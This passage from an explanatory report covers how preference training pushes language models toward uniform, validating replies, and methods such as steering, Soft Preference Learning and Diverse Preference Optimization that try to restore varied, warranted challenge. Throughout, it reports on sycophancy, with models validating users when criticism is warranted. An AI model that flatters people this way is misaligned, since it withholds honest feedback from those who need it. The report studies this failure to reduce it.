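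The two-stage training narrowed the gap between the probe's accuracy and the rate at which replies took the right approach. That rate was 44.9%, while the probe's accuracy was similar to before. Training a model to imitate human replies widened the gap. The probe was slightly more accurate, at 67.8%, but the replies took the right approach less often, 23.4% of the time. That model's choice between support and challenge was correct more often, but its replies expressed the choice in an unhelpful way.

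Kumar and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state as it writes. Steering Olmo 3 away from sycophancy raised warranted challenges only from 16% to 20%. Steering it towards a pattern taken from constructive challenges raised them to 39%, but also raised unwarranted challenges from 1% to 5%. Steering did not reliably improve the quality of the advice.

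### Preserving variety during preference training

Other methods try to stop preference tuning from removing variety in the first place. In ordinary preference tuning, a single setting, β, controls both how varied the model stays and how close it stays to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues separate these two jobs in a method called Soft Preference Learning. It maximises:

`average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy`

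A larger α rewards variety more. The cross-entropy measures how improbable the model's replies are under the reference model. In the ideal solution, a reply's probability is proportional to `π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α)`, where p is the share of raters who prefer that reply. Ordinary preference tuning sets α equal to β.

In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred validation, and ordinary tuning at β = 0.1 made the model validate 98% of the time. Raising α to 1 while keeping β at 0.1 lowers this to 60%, which matches the raters' preferences.

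The drawback is that the reference model now has less influence. If it writes one reply 1,000 times as often as another, and raters like both equally, the tuned model writes the first only about twice as often (1,000^0.1 ≈ 2). Some replies are rare because they are clumsy, so making them more common can lower quality. In tests on Mistral 7B, Slocum and colleagues found that a moderate setting worked best. Quality eventually fell as variety rose, but much more slowly than when they made the model's choice of words more random.

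Another approach changes which replies the model learns from. In Diverse Preference Optimization, Lanchantin and colleagues have the model write many replies, then train it to prefer the rarest good one over the most common poor one. Compared with ordinary preference tuning, this increased the variety of invented characters by up to 45.6% while maintaining quality. If it also worked for comforting replies, the model would be more likely to give the man with the silent friend a good but unusual reply, even if reassurance scored slightly higher.

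*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds a minimum quality standard, which MINT lacks. During training, a model answers each request six times, each time with a different numbered instruction such as "You are role 3". It earns a reward for making each answer different from the others, but only if the answer meets the quality standard. The trained model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, compared with 18 for the original model. Rewarding diversity alone made the answers much more varied, but their quality collapsed.

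No published study has tested any of these three methods on supportive replies, and success elsewhere might not transfer. With the numbered roles, for example, someone who wants ideas can read all six answers and keep the best, but a person in distress usually gets one reply. Something still has to choose which role answers, and a role's number contains no information about what the person needs.

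### What developers' guidelines ask for

Developers also influence tone through the written guidelines they train models to follow. OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, leave much of the tone to the user. OpenAI describes most of the document as defaults that users and developers can override, within limits the company sets. *Our approach to the Model Spec* justifies following people's instructions partly by the value OpenAI places on human autonomy. Under these rules, the student could ask ChatGPT to skip the sympathy and criticise his revision plan.

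In October 2026, OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance is now based on five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style advice because it expects more capable models to use judgement in cases that instructions don't cover.

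Fewer rules about style give a model more room to vary its approach, but they don't ensure that it will. A caring reply to a disappointed student could validate the disappointment or point out that the student's way of revising isn't working. If raters or AI graders slightly prefer validation, training could still lead the model to offer it nearly every time.

Letting users choose a chatbot's manner would create some variety, though perhaps not in how replies begin. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues asked 148 undergraduates what they would want from a chatbot acting as a friend and from one acting as a coach. The students wanted warmth and humour from the friend and focused, reliable guidance from the coach, but they valued listening and validation in both. Students who trusted AI more were more likely to choose the friend, and at every level of trust only a minority preferred the coach. A setting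 also helps only users who know what to ask for, and someone who needs to hear that he is at fault is unlikely to ask for that.
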